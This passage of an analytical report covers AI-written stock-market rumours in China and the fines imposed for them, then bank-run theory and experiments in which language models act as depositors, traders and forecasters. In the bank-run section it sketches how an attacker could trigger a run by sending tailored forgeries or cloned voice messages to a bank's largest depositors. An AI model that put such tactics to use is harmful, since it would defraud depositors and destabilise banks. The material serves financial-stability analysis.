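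On a Monday, a man named Lu Runkai used an app to generate an article claiming that VAT on games and other internet services would rise from 6 to 32 percent, and he posted it in full. Internet shares fell sharply the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *Tencent, Other Chinese Tech Stocks Drop After VAT Hike Rumor* that Tencent, which earns much of its revenue from games, dropped by as much as 6.3 percent and closed 2.9 percent lower. At its low, the company was worth over $40 billion less than the day before.

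| Shares on 3 February 2026 | Largest fall | Close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | −6.3% | −2.9% |
| Alibaba | −5% | −1.4% |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | −7.7% | −4.6% |
| Hang Seng Tech Index | −3.4% | −1.1% |
| Century Huatong (games, mainland China) | over −9% | over +2% |

Brokers and local tax officials rejected the rumour the same day. Deep News' *Game Stocks Plunge in "Deep V" Volatility* cites a note from the brokerage Everbright Securities, which said the 32 percent figure was the rate of a consumption tax on liquor and had been mistaken for a VAT rate.

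It is very hard to say how much of the fall Lu's article caused. The telecoms tax rise was real and might have frightened investors on its own. People had also been spreading tax rumours for weeks. According to the regulator's penalty decisions, a securities professional named Zong Jianshu invented a story about tax rates and posted it in a WeChat group on 16 December 2025. Investors were also worried about Tencent's AI spending and its expensive chatbot promotion.

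An index of mainland game companies finished the day up more than 3.4 percent, although a tax on games would have hurt them at least as much as Tencent. This suggests that mainland investors had stopped believing the rumour by the close. If investors in Hong Kong had also stopped believing it, something else was keeping Tencent's shares down. *HK Stock Market Move*, a market bulletin, later reported the shares at HK$541.50, nearly 13 percent lower over five trading days. The rumour may have contributed to that decline even after it was denied, but Tencent's other problems are at least as good an explanation.

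### Liability for passing on what an AI wrote

China's securities regulator, the CSRC, fined Lu 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) for publishing the article without checking it, which broke the law whether or not he knew it was false. It fined the blogger Chen Guanghua the same amount for repeating the tax story to his 1.03 million followers. Ma Xingrui, who worked in the securities industry, was fined 300,000 yuan for copying Zong's message into other WeChat groups. Zong, whom the police had already fined, was banned from the industry for five years. None of the four made any illegal gain, according to *2名证券从业人员、1名百万粉丝财经博主编造虚假信息被罚* (2026), a report on the decisions by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

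Ma only forwarded a message, apparently with no AI involved, but she received a larger fine than the man who published the AI article. The regulator seems to have cared more about her profession than about how the text was produced.

The date of Chen's post is uncertain. The news agency places it on 3 February, the day of the fall, but *使用APP“智能生成”文章、发布虚假信息……4人编造和传播虚假信息被处罚* (薄, 2026) dates it to 17 December. If the December date is right, the post cannot have set off the selling on 3 February.

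On 20 November 2026 the CSRC and the police published four model cases, starting with the tax rumour, in 中国证监会's *证监公安依法联合处罚资本市场虚假信息行为，公布4起典型案例* (2026). In the second case, a man named Xiang and several others used AI in March 2026 to write a false report that the CSRC was suspending new share listings, and posted it through more than 20 accounts. The regulator disclosed no use of AI in the other two. In one, a man named Han altered a screenshot of a news flash to invent a warning against a company's boss. In the other, a person named Sha made up a story that a listed company had registered plans to cut 30 percent of its staff. The police punished the people in the last three cases.

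In *AI生成、顺手一转被追责？*, 崔 (2026), a reporter for a Chinese business newspaper, drew a lesson for ordinary investors: passing on something they had not verified was enough to make Lu and Chen liable.

Blaming AI has not worked as a defence either. In August 2025 Feng Pengpeng published a false article about a surge in chip orders at a listed company. Ban Keke rewrote it in more dramatic terms, then told the Beijing regulator that an AI tool had produced the text and that she had meant no harm. The regulator fined her 250,000 yuan and Feng 200,000 yuan. Ban had earned 173.70 yuan (about $25) from the article and Feng 119.83 yuan.

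Feng, Lu and Chen all received the minimum fine, although the amounts look disproportionate. According to *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), anyone whose illegal gains are below 200,000 yuan faces a fine of between 200,000 and 2 million yuan.

Some people fabricate market news to attract readers rather than to profit from trading. On 20 May 2026 a woman named Wang used an LLM to write an article of about 3,000 Chinese characters on the stock market and posted it on Toutiao, a news app, according to the state news agency's report *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (新华网, 2026). The article made false claims about stamp duty and about rules that would let investors sell shares on the day they bought them. Police in Sichuan found that she had hoped to earn money from the traffic. They penalised her, and the article came down. Her motive fits Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's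 model, in which producers publish cheap falsehoods for advertising revenue, better than it fits the usual picture of a market manipulator.

The published accounts of the chip, share-listing and stamp duty stories include no price changes. China's penalties therefore show that people are using AI to write market rumours, but they are a poor measure of how much those rumours move prices.

### The cases nobody catches

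The price effects of false stories seem to fade quickly, partly because the denial that exposes a story as false also brings the price back. If nobody denies a rumour about a small company, the price may stay wrong, and nobody will list the episode as a fabrication.

Large companies have press officers, many analysts and investors ready to trade against an absurd price. Small companies have much less of this protection. The SEC also accused Nedev and his associates of two earlier schemes. Shares in Tower Group, an insurer, rose 32 percent in May 2014 after a false press release about a bid. Shares in Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory, a small confectioner, rose 4.6 percent after a false EDGAR filing in December 2012. The SEC brought its case three weeks after the Avon filing, but a year after the Tower release and two and a half years after the Rocky Mountain filing. Investors may have seen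 through the earlier bids within hours, so these delays are better evidence of how long culprits stay hidden than of how long prices stay wrong.

Regulators also find only some of the people responsible. The CSRC handled 19 false-information cases in 2025, according to its enforcement summary, *CSRC* (2026). In December 2025 it and China's internet regulator also closed or penalised a batch of accounts, and Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025) reports that some had invented government policies. The number of false posts about Chinese shares must be far higher than 19. Sun, Nedev and Jakob all traded in ways that investigators could connect to them. A more careful forger might avoid this by trading small amounts over several months in shares that few people watch.

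News coverage also creates a bias in the other direction, because journalists write about the fakes that move prices. Most fakes probably don't, so the average forgery does much less damage than the Emulex one did.

### Why none of these became a crisis

None of these episodes grew into a financial crisis, probably mainly because prices recovered before lenders had to act. Suppose again that a fund has $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, this time all invested in the shares that make up the Hang Seng Tech Index. At the low on 3 February 2026, the index was down 3.4 percent, which would have left the fund with $6.6 million of its own money. It would have had to sell $30.6 million of shares to bring its assets back to ten times its capital. By the close, the index was down 1.1 percent, and the fund would have had to sell only $9.9 million.

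A few hours of recovery would have cut the forced sale by two-thirds. Few funds borrow this heavily against shares, and a lender might wait until the end of the day before asking for cash. But if many funds had borrowed this much, and their lenders had demanded cash within minutes, forced sales at the low could have kept prices down after the denial.

The content of the stories also limited the harm. The Emulex hoax concerned only one company, and a trading halt gave investors time to learn the truth. The White House and Pentagon reports were easy to disprove because anyone nearby could check. A rumour that a bank is hiding losses would be much harder to disprove.

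### What AI adds

AI has made false stories much faster and easier to write. Sun produced 13 articles in less time than many people would need for one, and Xiang's group could fill more than 20 accounts. Similar versions of a story can now appear on many platforms at once, and ordinary investors find it harder to tell whether they are true, according to a commentary in *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万* (2026), from the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Someone who sees the same claim in several places may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

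The main obstacle to moving prices with false information was getting access to a channel that investors already trusted: a press release service, a news agency's account or the SEC's database. Writing was a smaller obstacle, since Jakob needed only one press release and the hackers of 2013 needed only twelve words. Sun had no trusted channel, and the 17 articles reached fewer people than a single post by a popular blogger might.

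An insider can mislead investors without forging anything. In March 2026 a Chinese regulator fined Shuangliang Eco-Energy, a listed company, 13 million yuan ($1.9 million) for misleading statements that played on investors' excitement about commercial spaceflight, as Shi (2026) reported in *Strict curbs on misleading info to guard investors*. The fine was more than 30 times Sun's.

AI does not by itself give a forger access to an official or widely followed account, though it may help the forger steal that access, for example by writing a convincing email to a newspaper's staff or imitating a manager's voice on the phone. For now, the best protection against a false filing or news report is probably still to secure the few channels that move prices, rather than to try to recognise AI writing.

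That protection would be weaker if investors came to trust AI apps as they now trust news agencies. Lu published an app's output without having to break into anything. The newspaper commentary also warns that LLMs may absorb false articles and repeat them to users asking about the same subject. Those users would probably not see that a claim came from an anonymous account like Sun's. But a careful model could also have stopped the tax rumour, because China's VAT law, which had taken effect a month earlier, contains only three rates: 6, 9 and 13 percent.

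## Could false AI content set off a bank run?

False AI content could set off a bank run, but probably only at a bank that is already weak or has many uninsured deposits. No known bank run has started with AI-generated content. A false story is most likely to do lasting damage at a bank, because a bank cannot undo the asset sales it makes to repay frightened depositors.

### How a rumour can make itself true

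Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. In the model, a bank that has to repay many depositors at once sells its long-term loans at a discount, which leaves less for those who stay. Each depositor's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do. Either nearly everyone stays or everyone runs, and the model does not predict which, but anything that makes depositors expect a run can start one.

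Suppose the pump maker and 14 other companies each have $1 million in a small bank. The bank has $1.125 million in cash and $15.075 million in loans. The loans will pay back 13.1 percent more than that at maturity, but the bank would get only 85 cents on the dollar if it sold them early. Each company can take out its $1 million now or wait and receive $1.114 million. These numbers come from a simulation in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), but the dollar units are added here.

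The first withdrawals use up the cash. After that, the bank has to sell $1.18 of loans to raise each dollar, and those loans would have paid $1.33 at maturity. Paying out the dollar cancels only $1.11 of what the bank would have owed, so the bank loses about 22 cents on each dollar it pays out this way.

| Companies that leave | What the bank will have at maturity | What it will owe those who stayed | Difference |
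| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $18.17 million | $16.71 million | +$1.46 million |
| 4 | $13.22 million | $12.25 million | +$0.97 million |
| 8 | $7.90 million | $7.80 million | +$0.10 million |
| 9 | $6.57 million | $6.68 million | −$0.11 million |

The bank can survive eight withdrawals but not nine. If it fails at that point and has to sell everything, the six remaining companies get about 82 cents on the dollar.

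If the pump maker's finance chief cares only about the average outcome, she should withdraw once she thinks there is more than a 39 percent chance that nine others will. Even if she knows the rumour is false, she may withdraw because she expects the others to believe it. A denial from the bank may not reassure her much, since a failing bank would issue the same denial.

Real losses make a bank much more likely to fail in a run. If the loans lost 5 percent of their value, both at maturity and in an early sale, the bank could still pay everyone who waited, but it would now take only five withdrawals to make it fail.

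### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups in California, had put much of its money into long-term bonds. These lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured.

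The depositors were therefore reacting to real losses. The Financial Stability Board's *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024) found similar weaknesses at several banks that suffered runs in 2022 and 2023, including rapid growth, poor management and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, compared these runs with earlier ones in a survey of more than 70 banks.

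| | Earlier runs (median) | Runs of 2022–23 (median) | SVB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of deposits withdrawn | 10% | 24% | about 24% |
| Share withdrawn per day | 1% | 7% | about 24% |

The total for SVB would have been more than 80 percent of deposits if the board had counted withdrawals that customers had requested but not yet received. Some of the other recent runs were no faster than earlier ones. The survey relied mostly on public information, so it probably missed runs that banks survived quietly.

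*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examined whether social media made the 2023 turmoil worse, using tweets about listed US banks. The sample was roughly 5.4 million tweets from the start of 2023 to 14 March, according to Fortune (2023). The study found that during the run on SVB, the third of banks with the most Twitter exposure beforehand lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value. Uninsured deposits and losses on bonds did not explain the difference.

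In hourly data from the run, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted falls in a bank's share price, especially if the bank was already at high risk of a run. Attention added to the risk, particularly when people retweeted the posts widely, but negative wording did not. If that is right, an attacker would gain more from getting people to pass a rumour on than from making it sound alarming. AI can produce the posts, but it cannot guarantee that real depositors will see them.

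*Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) reports that tweets with SVB's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, two and a half hours before tweets that used the bank's name. Investors seem to have been discussing the bank before the general public. A 2024 version of the study (Cookson and colleagues) found that the hourly effects were stronger for tweets from the start-up community, whose members were probably depositors. They may simply have been warning each other about a real problem.

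The main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns share prices rather than withdrawals. The Financial Stability Board found no conclusive evidence of a similar effect on deposits. It also noted that the companies and wealthy clients at the centre of these runs had other sources of information, and that the banks' share prices tended to fall before the runs began. Posts on Twitter may therefore have partly reflected the alarm rather than caused it.

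Evidence that social media affects deposits is mixed. The board cites a 2018 study of Italian banks in which negative tweets were associated with slower growth in household deposits, mainly at troubled banks. But iason (2025) summarises a European Central Bank paper that found no robust causal link between social media and deposit flows in Europe, apart from isolated cases such as Credit Suisse. The paper's data may have been too infrequent to detect a run that lasted hours.

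The Financial Stability Board found "some evidence" that social media influenced depositors, but warned that it was difficult to draw definitive conclusions. The posts it describes from March 2023 were mostly people discussing real events, not a campaign of lies. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) overstates this finding when it says the board confirmed that social media manipulation influenced depositors.

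### Would people act on an AI-made rumour?

In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a British study of this kind of campaign. They used AI to make false headlines, fake websites and social media posts, and showed examples to bank customers. According to CISO2CISO, a security news site, the false content's central message was "Customer funds are not safe".

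Tech Monitor reports that the researchers polled 500 UK residents. After seeing the material, 33.6 percent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 percent were somewhat likely to. The ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) reports that roughly 80 percent said they were likely to share the material.

The researchers then projected that a real campaign of 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At the average UK balance of £8,267, withdrawals would total about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also share the story. The Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports the study's estimate that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million.

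These projections are almost certainly far too high. The total of 405 people in every 1,000 equals everyone who answered "extremely likely" plus about a quarter of those who answered "somewhat likely", and the researchers assumed that each would move a full average balance. Telling a survey that you would move your money takes no effort, while moving a bank account means changing salary payments and bills. The survey also drew people's attention to material that most would scroll past. If £10 moved £1 million, anyone with £10,000 could take £1 billion out of the British banking system, and although perhaps nobody has tried, fraudsters and hostile governments have had the means for several years.

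Suppose only one in 100 of those 405 people would really withdraw. A bank with £10 billion in deposits and average balances has about 1.2 million customers. If every one of them saw the rumour, about 4,900 would withdraw a total of £40 million, or 0.4 percent of deposits. Almost any bank could pay that in cash. The danger would come if other customers saw them leaving and followed.

The published accounts also don't mention a comparison group that saw the bank's denial or a reminder about deposit insurance. Britain insured deposits up to £85,000 per person at each bank at the time (the limit is now £120,000), so someone with the average balance would have lost nothing if the bank had failed.

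The researchers cite First Republic, a US bank that collapsed in May 2023, as an example of how bot networks can speed up a failure. But about 68 percent of its deposits were uninsured and it had large unrealised losses, so it would have been in danger even without bots. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the study's scenario as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because no AI-caused run had occurred.

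### Banks whose depositors are language models

Researchers cannot ethically start a real bank run, so some have simulated one with LLMs as the depositors. Fu and colleagues gave 15 LLM depositors accounts at the bank in the worked example. In each of up to 12 rounds, every depositor received figures for the bank's cash, its loans and the others' withdrawals in the previous round, then gave a probability of withdrawing. A random draw using that probability decided whether the depositor withdrew. The researchers tested seven models, including two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, with five trials each.

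The bank failed in 27 of the 35 trials, or 77 percent. It failed in every trial with four of the models and in none with DeepSeek's. Fu and colleagues then tried three ways of letting depositors commit to staying.

| Arrangement | Failures in 35 trials | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No commitments | 27 | 77% |
| The bank pays depositors who promise to stay | 16 | 46% |
| The bank asks for promises without paying | 10 | 29% |
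| Depositors form their own coalition | 9 | 26% |

All nine failures with coalitions came from the two OpenAI models. Part of the improvement is mechanical, because coalition members must go through a slow exit procedure before withdrawing. Once depositors with about $6.5 million of the $15 million are locked in, the rest cannot make the bank fail, and coalitions locked in an average of $6.35 million in the first round alone. Coalitions also made depositors who had not joined less likely to withdraw, keeping the probability near 20 percent, whereas without commitments it rose towards 53 percent.

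Fu and colleagues deliberately chose numbers that made failure likely if depositors did not coordinate, so the 77 percent does not estimate how often real banks would fail. They also told depositors that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of higher risk, and the instructions mentioned neither deposit insurance nor a central bank. Nobody spread a rumour in these trials, so they test how readily LLMs withdraw money without one and do not test how easily false content can mislead them.

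Asking depositors every round for their probability of leaving also makes the bank more fragile than it looks, because even small chances compound. If each depositor reported a steady 7 percent chance of leaving, 58 percent of them would leave within 12 rounds, enough to make the bank fail.

But fragile settings only partly explain the failures. In a version with more cash and more profitable loans, between 11 and 12 of the 15 depositors would have had to leave before the bank became insolvent, yet it still failed in 17 of 20 trials with four of the models. These LLMs seem quick to run, but the study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have done better at the same bank.

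In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) did compare GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with people. They gave it the choices from an earlier laboratory experiment in which people picked between a safer bank and a riskier one, then decided whether to withdraw early. Like the human players, the model chose the safer bank more often as the danger rose, and it withdrew early mainly when the danger was high. Its choices varied less than theirs. The comparison covers only first-round decisions in one experiment, so it is better evidence for the direction of the model's reactions than for their size.

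The main simulation had three banks, modelled on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank. Depositors could read posts by others in a network that the researchers shaped with Twitter data from March 2023. SVB failed after losing 30 percent of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40 percent, while the regional bank lost 6 percent and survived. Overall, 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5 percent of insured ones.

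Rajan and Ruaño also varied the links between the banks and ran each combination 20 times. First Republic never failed when they removed every link. It failed in 20 percent of trials when the only link was some shared customers, and in 5 percent when the only link was a social network among each bank's depositors. It failed in 65 percent with both, and in 85 percent when news of SVB's distress could also spread directly. A rumour may therefore do much more harm when a bank's customers know each other and also bank elsewhere.

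The order in which the banks failed is weak evidence that the model is realistic, because the researchers built much of that order into it. They scripted SVB's decline, counted it as failed after a smaller share of withdrawals than the other banks, and cut the spread of bad news to the regional bank by 80 percent. The model's withdrawals by insured depositors also look too high. The Financial Stability Board found that outflows in the real US runs were largely in uninsured deposits, and ordinary households apparently played little part.

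### Why a rumour may fail

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government guaranteed every company's $1 million in the worked example, those that stayed would receive $1.114 million or, at worst, $1 million, so no company would gain by leaving early, whatever the others did. Insured customers might still leave because they don't know about the guarantee or fear losing access for a few days, but their deposits are safe while they wait for the facts.

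A central bank could lend the bank cash against its loans, so that it would not have to sell them at a discount. The bank could then survive any number of withdrawals, as long as the interest on the emergency loan was less than the 11.4 percent it had promised depositors. This lending would protect a bank from a purely false rumour, but it would not save one whose loans had lost more than about 9 percent of their value, because that bank could not pay all its depositors even if they all waited.

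False rumours have caused runs before, and these defences have worked. In June 2014, just after another Bulgarian bank had collapsed, anonymous emails and text messages set off a run on First Investment Bank, one of the country's largest. Customers withdrew about 800 million lev (roughly $550 million) in a day. The government provided emergency funding and the bank survived. In 2019 customers queued at some London branches of Metro Bank after a false WhatsApp message about its finances, and that bank also survived.

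Central bank lending and deposit insurance both have gaps as defences against a run. A bank can borrow quickly only if it has already arranged to pledge its assets to the central bank, and SVB had not prepared well enough. According to the Financial Stability Board, depositors left so fast in a few of the recent runs that no amount of liquidity would have saved the bank. US authorities stopped the wider panic partly by protecting all depositors at SVB and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit, but large depositors cannot be sure that a government will do this again.

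A forger would most need to frighten those large depositors. At Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, the 60 largest depositors held about 40 percent of all deposits. They had more to lose than a household with £8,267, and probably better ways to check a story. But instead of having to fool a million people with advertisements, an attacker could send each of 60 finance chiefs a tailored forgery, such as a regulator's letter or a cloned voice message. That might be enough to start a run if the bank had real losses and each finance chief expected the others to withdraw their money first.

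## Do AI advisers and traders follow the crowd?

LLMs rarely copy other traders, but many chase rising prices, and most give some weight to an opinion that comes with the material they read. Results from experiments in 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI will calm or destabilize markets, largely because the experiments test different ways of following a crowd.

### How copying can start a cascade

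Suppose a share in the pump maker will be worth either $100 or nothing, with even odds, and anyone can buy or sell one at a fixed price of $50. Investors decide one after another. Each has done research that has a 70 percent chance of being right, and can see what earlier investors did but not what they found. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that sensible people in roughly this position can end up ignoring their own research.

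If the first investor finds good news, she puts the chance that the shares are worth $100 at 70 percent and buys. A second investor who also finds good news has two good findings, his own and the one he infers from her purchase. Each multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, so his estimate is 84.5 percent and he buys too. The third investor finds bad news. That cancels one of the two good findings and leaves her at 70 percent, so she still buys at $50. The fourth knows that the third would have bought whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her purchase and is in the same position as she was. From then on everyone buys whatever they find, which is called an information cascade.

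If investors who are exactly undecided follow their own research, a cascade starts as soon as the numbers of purchases and sales differ by two. This takes about three and a half decisions on average, so a thousand investors may be acting on what three or four of them found. About 16 percent of these cascades go the wrong way, whereas pooling all thousand investors' findings would almost never give the wrong answer.

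### What changes when the price moves

Share prices change as people buy. In 1998 Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky studied a market in which a dealer resets the price after every trade to the expected value given all the trades so far. In such a market, the third investor would have to pay $84.50 for a share she values at $70. She sells, and the price then reflects her bad news.

| Investor | Own research | If the price stays at $50 | If the price adjusts fully |
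| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Good | Values the share at $70, buys | Price $50, values it at $70, buys |
| Second | Good | Values it at $84.50, buys | Price $70, values it at $84.50, buys |
| Third | Bad | Values it at $70, buys | Price $84.50, values it at $70, sells |
| Fourth | Bad | Values it at $70, buys | Price $70, values it at $50, sells |

Copying becomes profitable again if the dealer doubts that there is any news. Suppose the dealer thinks there is a 15 percent chance that something has happened to the company, in which case 95 percent of traders would have a finding about it. The dealer then assumes each trade has about a 14 percent chance of being based on a finding, so two purchases raise the price only to about $58. An investor with her own finding knows that something has happened. After two purchases she would value the shares at about $84, or at $69 if her finding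 is bad, so she buys at $58 either way. This herding lasts only until the price has risen far enough for investors' own findings to affect their decisions again.

Cascades can therefore occur only when the price lags behind what traders can infer from each other. Bank deposits are an extreme case, because until the bank fails, depositors can withdraw their money in full no matter how many others have already left.

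### Four LLMs take a test for professionals

In 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment based on Avery and Zemsky's model. They recruited 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London and divided them into groups of eight. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Before each trade, everyone stated what they would do after a white signal (good news) and after a blue one (bad news). Either signal was right 70 percent of the time. A computer then picked one person, revealed a signal to that person alone and carried out the matching decision. Because participants answered for both signals, the researchers could tell when someone was ignoring the signal.

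In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with LLMs in place of the professionals. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all eight traders in a group, with a record of its own earlier decisions and reasons.

The LLMs followed their private signals in 61 percent of decisions when the price adjusted fully and in 97 percent when it adjusted slowly. For the professionals the figures were 46 and 51 percent. Hansen and Lee count a decision as a cascade if the trader would make the same trade whatever the signal. On that count, cascades made up 9 and 0 percent of the LLMs' decisions, against 19 and 12 percent of the professionals'. (The paper's introduction rounds the human figure to about 20 percent.)

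A cascade in this sense can also go against the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2026) split the human cascades by direction in a later presentation, also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

| Decision | Professionals, full adjustment | LLMs, full adjustment | Professionals, slow adjustment | LLMs, slow adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
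| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Trades with the crowd whatever the signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trades against the crowd whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Makes the same trade when purchases equal sales | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Never trades | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Does the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

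Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles driven by herding. But the professionals followed the crowd in only 5 or 6 percent of their decisions, so there was little herding for AI to reduce. The main difference between the professionals and the LLMs was how often they declined to trade.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. When the price adjusted fully, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71 percent. Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37 and 38 percent, less often than the professionals did.

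### Independence or a failure to learn?

The LLMs avoided following the crowd mostly because they ignored earlier trades. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 read the reasons the models gave for their decisions. In about 63 percent of these explanations, the model valued the asset at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded before.

In one round with slow price adjustment, the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that after a bad signal the asset would be worth 30, so it would sell and expect to make about 32. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 even after a bad signal, so selling had an expected loss of about 21. In another round, with full adjustment, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row. Two LLM traders were ready to buy even after a bad signal, because 15.52 was less than 30. Because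 they ignored the earlier trades, the models did not follow the crowd in the first round and were ready to trade against it in the second.

The same thing happened when the price was fixed, as in the 1992 models. Following the crowd would have been profitable in 38 percent of decisions, but the LLMs followed their own signals more than 99 percent of the time.

These mistakes cost the trader money but help the market, because each trade based on a private signal lets others learn from that signal. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model has a similar social benefit. But the benefit depends on each trader having its own signal, as in the experiment, where signals were drawn separately and everyone knew how accurate they were. If many chatbots have read the same news, the market gains much less from their ignoring each other's trades.

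A firm that uses an LLM to trade would presumably try to correct such costly mistakes. Hansen and Lee simulated this by adding a line to the prompt whenever following the crowd would maximise expected profit. The line told the model that it was optimal to "follow the herd". When prices adjusted slowly, the LLMs then followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions, although doing so would have maximised expected profit in 82 percent. One of the models, Nova Pro, never followed the crowd. The LLMs' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

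The result shows that most of these models herd when instructed to, but not that they would discover the strategy on their own if told only to make money. Hansen and Lee also raised the stakes to a million pounds per unit, which made little difference. When they told the models to act like typical people driven partly by greed and fear, the models followed their signals in 90 percent of decisions with full adjustment, up from 61 percent.

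### When red means good

Hansen and Lee then replaced white and blue with other colours. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models behaved much as before. With those meanings reversed, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 97 to 51 percent with slow adjustment, and from 61 to 20 percent with full adjustment.

Claude 3.5 bought on bad news and sold on good news every time. Llama 3 often bought regardless of the signal, apparently because it still treated green as a positive signal. Claude 3.7, the newest of the four models and able to reason before answering, was almost unaffected.

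Markets sometimes react to news in the opposite direction from usual. A weak jobs report, for example, can lift share prices if investors expect it to bring lower interest rates. If a model assumed that bad economic news lowers share prices, every copy of the model would misread that report.

Current models may well handle this better, given how Claude 3.7 did. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation still used them. Hansen and Lee warn that the findings may not predict how later models will behave. Later models might also herd more, since a model that reasons better should be better at noticing when other people's trades contain information.

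### Chasing the price

Traders can follow a crowd without seeing a single order if they expect a rising price to keep rising. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs for this with a market that Cars Hommes and others had designed for human volunteers. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. They see past prices but not each other's forecasts, and the market sets the price from those forecasts:

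price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The asset pays an average of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 percent, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. The agents know both numbers and can calculate this value, but they don't know the formula for the market price. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so forecasts well above the fundamental value can turn out nearly right.

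Agents earn up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast, and nothing if they miss by more than 7. Suppose five agents keep forecasting 80 and one keeps forecasting 60, which is the fundamental value. The price settles at about 76, so the five agents forecasting 80 each earn about 850 points per period and the one forecasting 60 earns nothing.

Saxena and colleagues counted it as a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

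| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 5 of 6 | 790 |
| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 of 17 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 of 20 | 919 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 6 of 15 | 428 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0 of 6 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 0 of 6 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0 of 6 | 60 |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles and three settled at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. Models of middling ability seem to be the most dangerous, because they can extrapolate a trend but don't calculate what the asset is worth. Qwen3-14B always produced a bubble when it could reason before answering, and never did with reasoning switched off. Its bubbles peaked in about 7 periods, compared with 16 for the humans, and took longer to deflate.

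The results from the three models that settled near 60 suggest that better AI would make markets calmer, but each of those models traded only with copies of itself. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles appeared in 52 percent of 50 runs, although only two of the six had produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. In 12 percent of the runs, the market was fairly calm for 25 periods before becoming unstable.

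They then placed a single GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend because this earned them little. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, and the bubbles built up more slowly. Gemini tried to predict the other models' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320, and the bubbles became sharper than with six Qwens. A capable model trying to earn money may therefore join a boom even when it could have recognised the boom, much like the investor in Morris and Shin's model who cares what everyone else will think.

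Some of the stronger models recognised the experiment from their training data. That may have helped them find the value of 60, although none knew how high the human bubbles had gone. Such recognition could also affect Hansen and Lee's results, since their prompt named the London laboratory and the original study had been published long before.

### Bubbles with the right answer in the prompt

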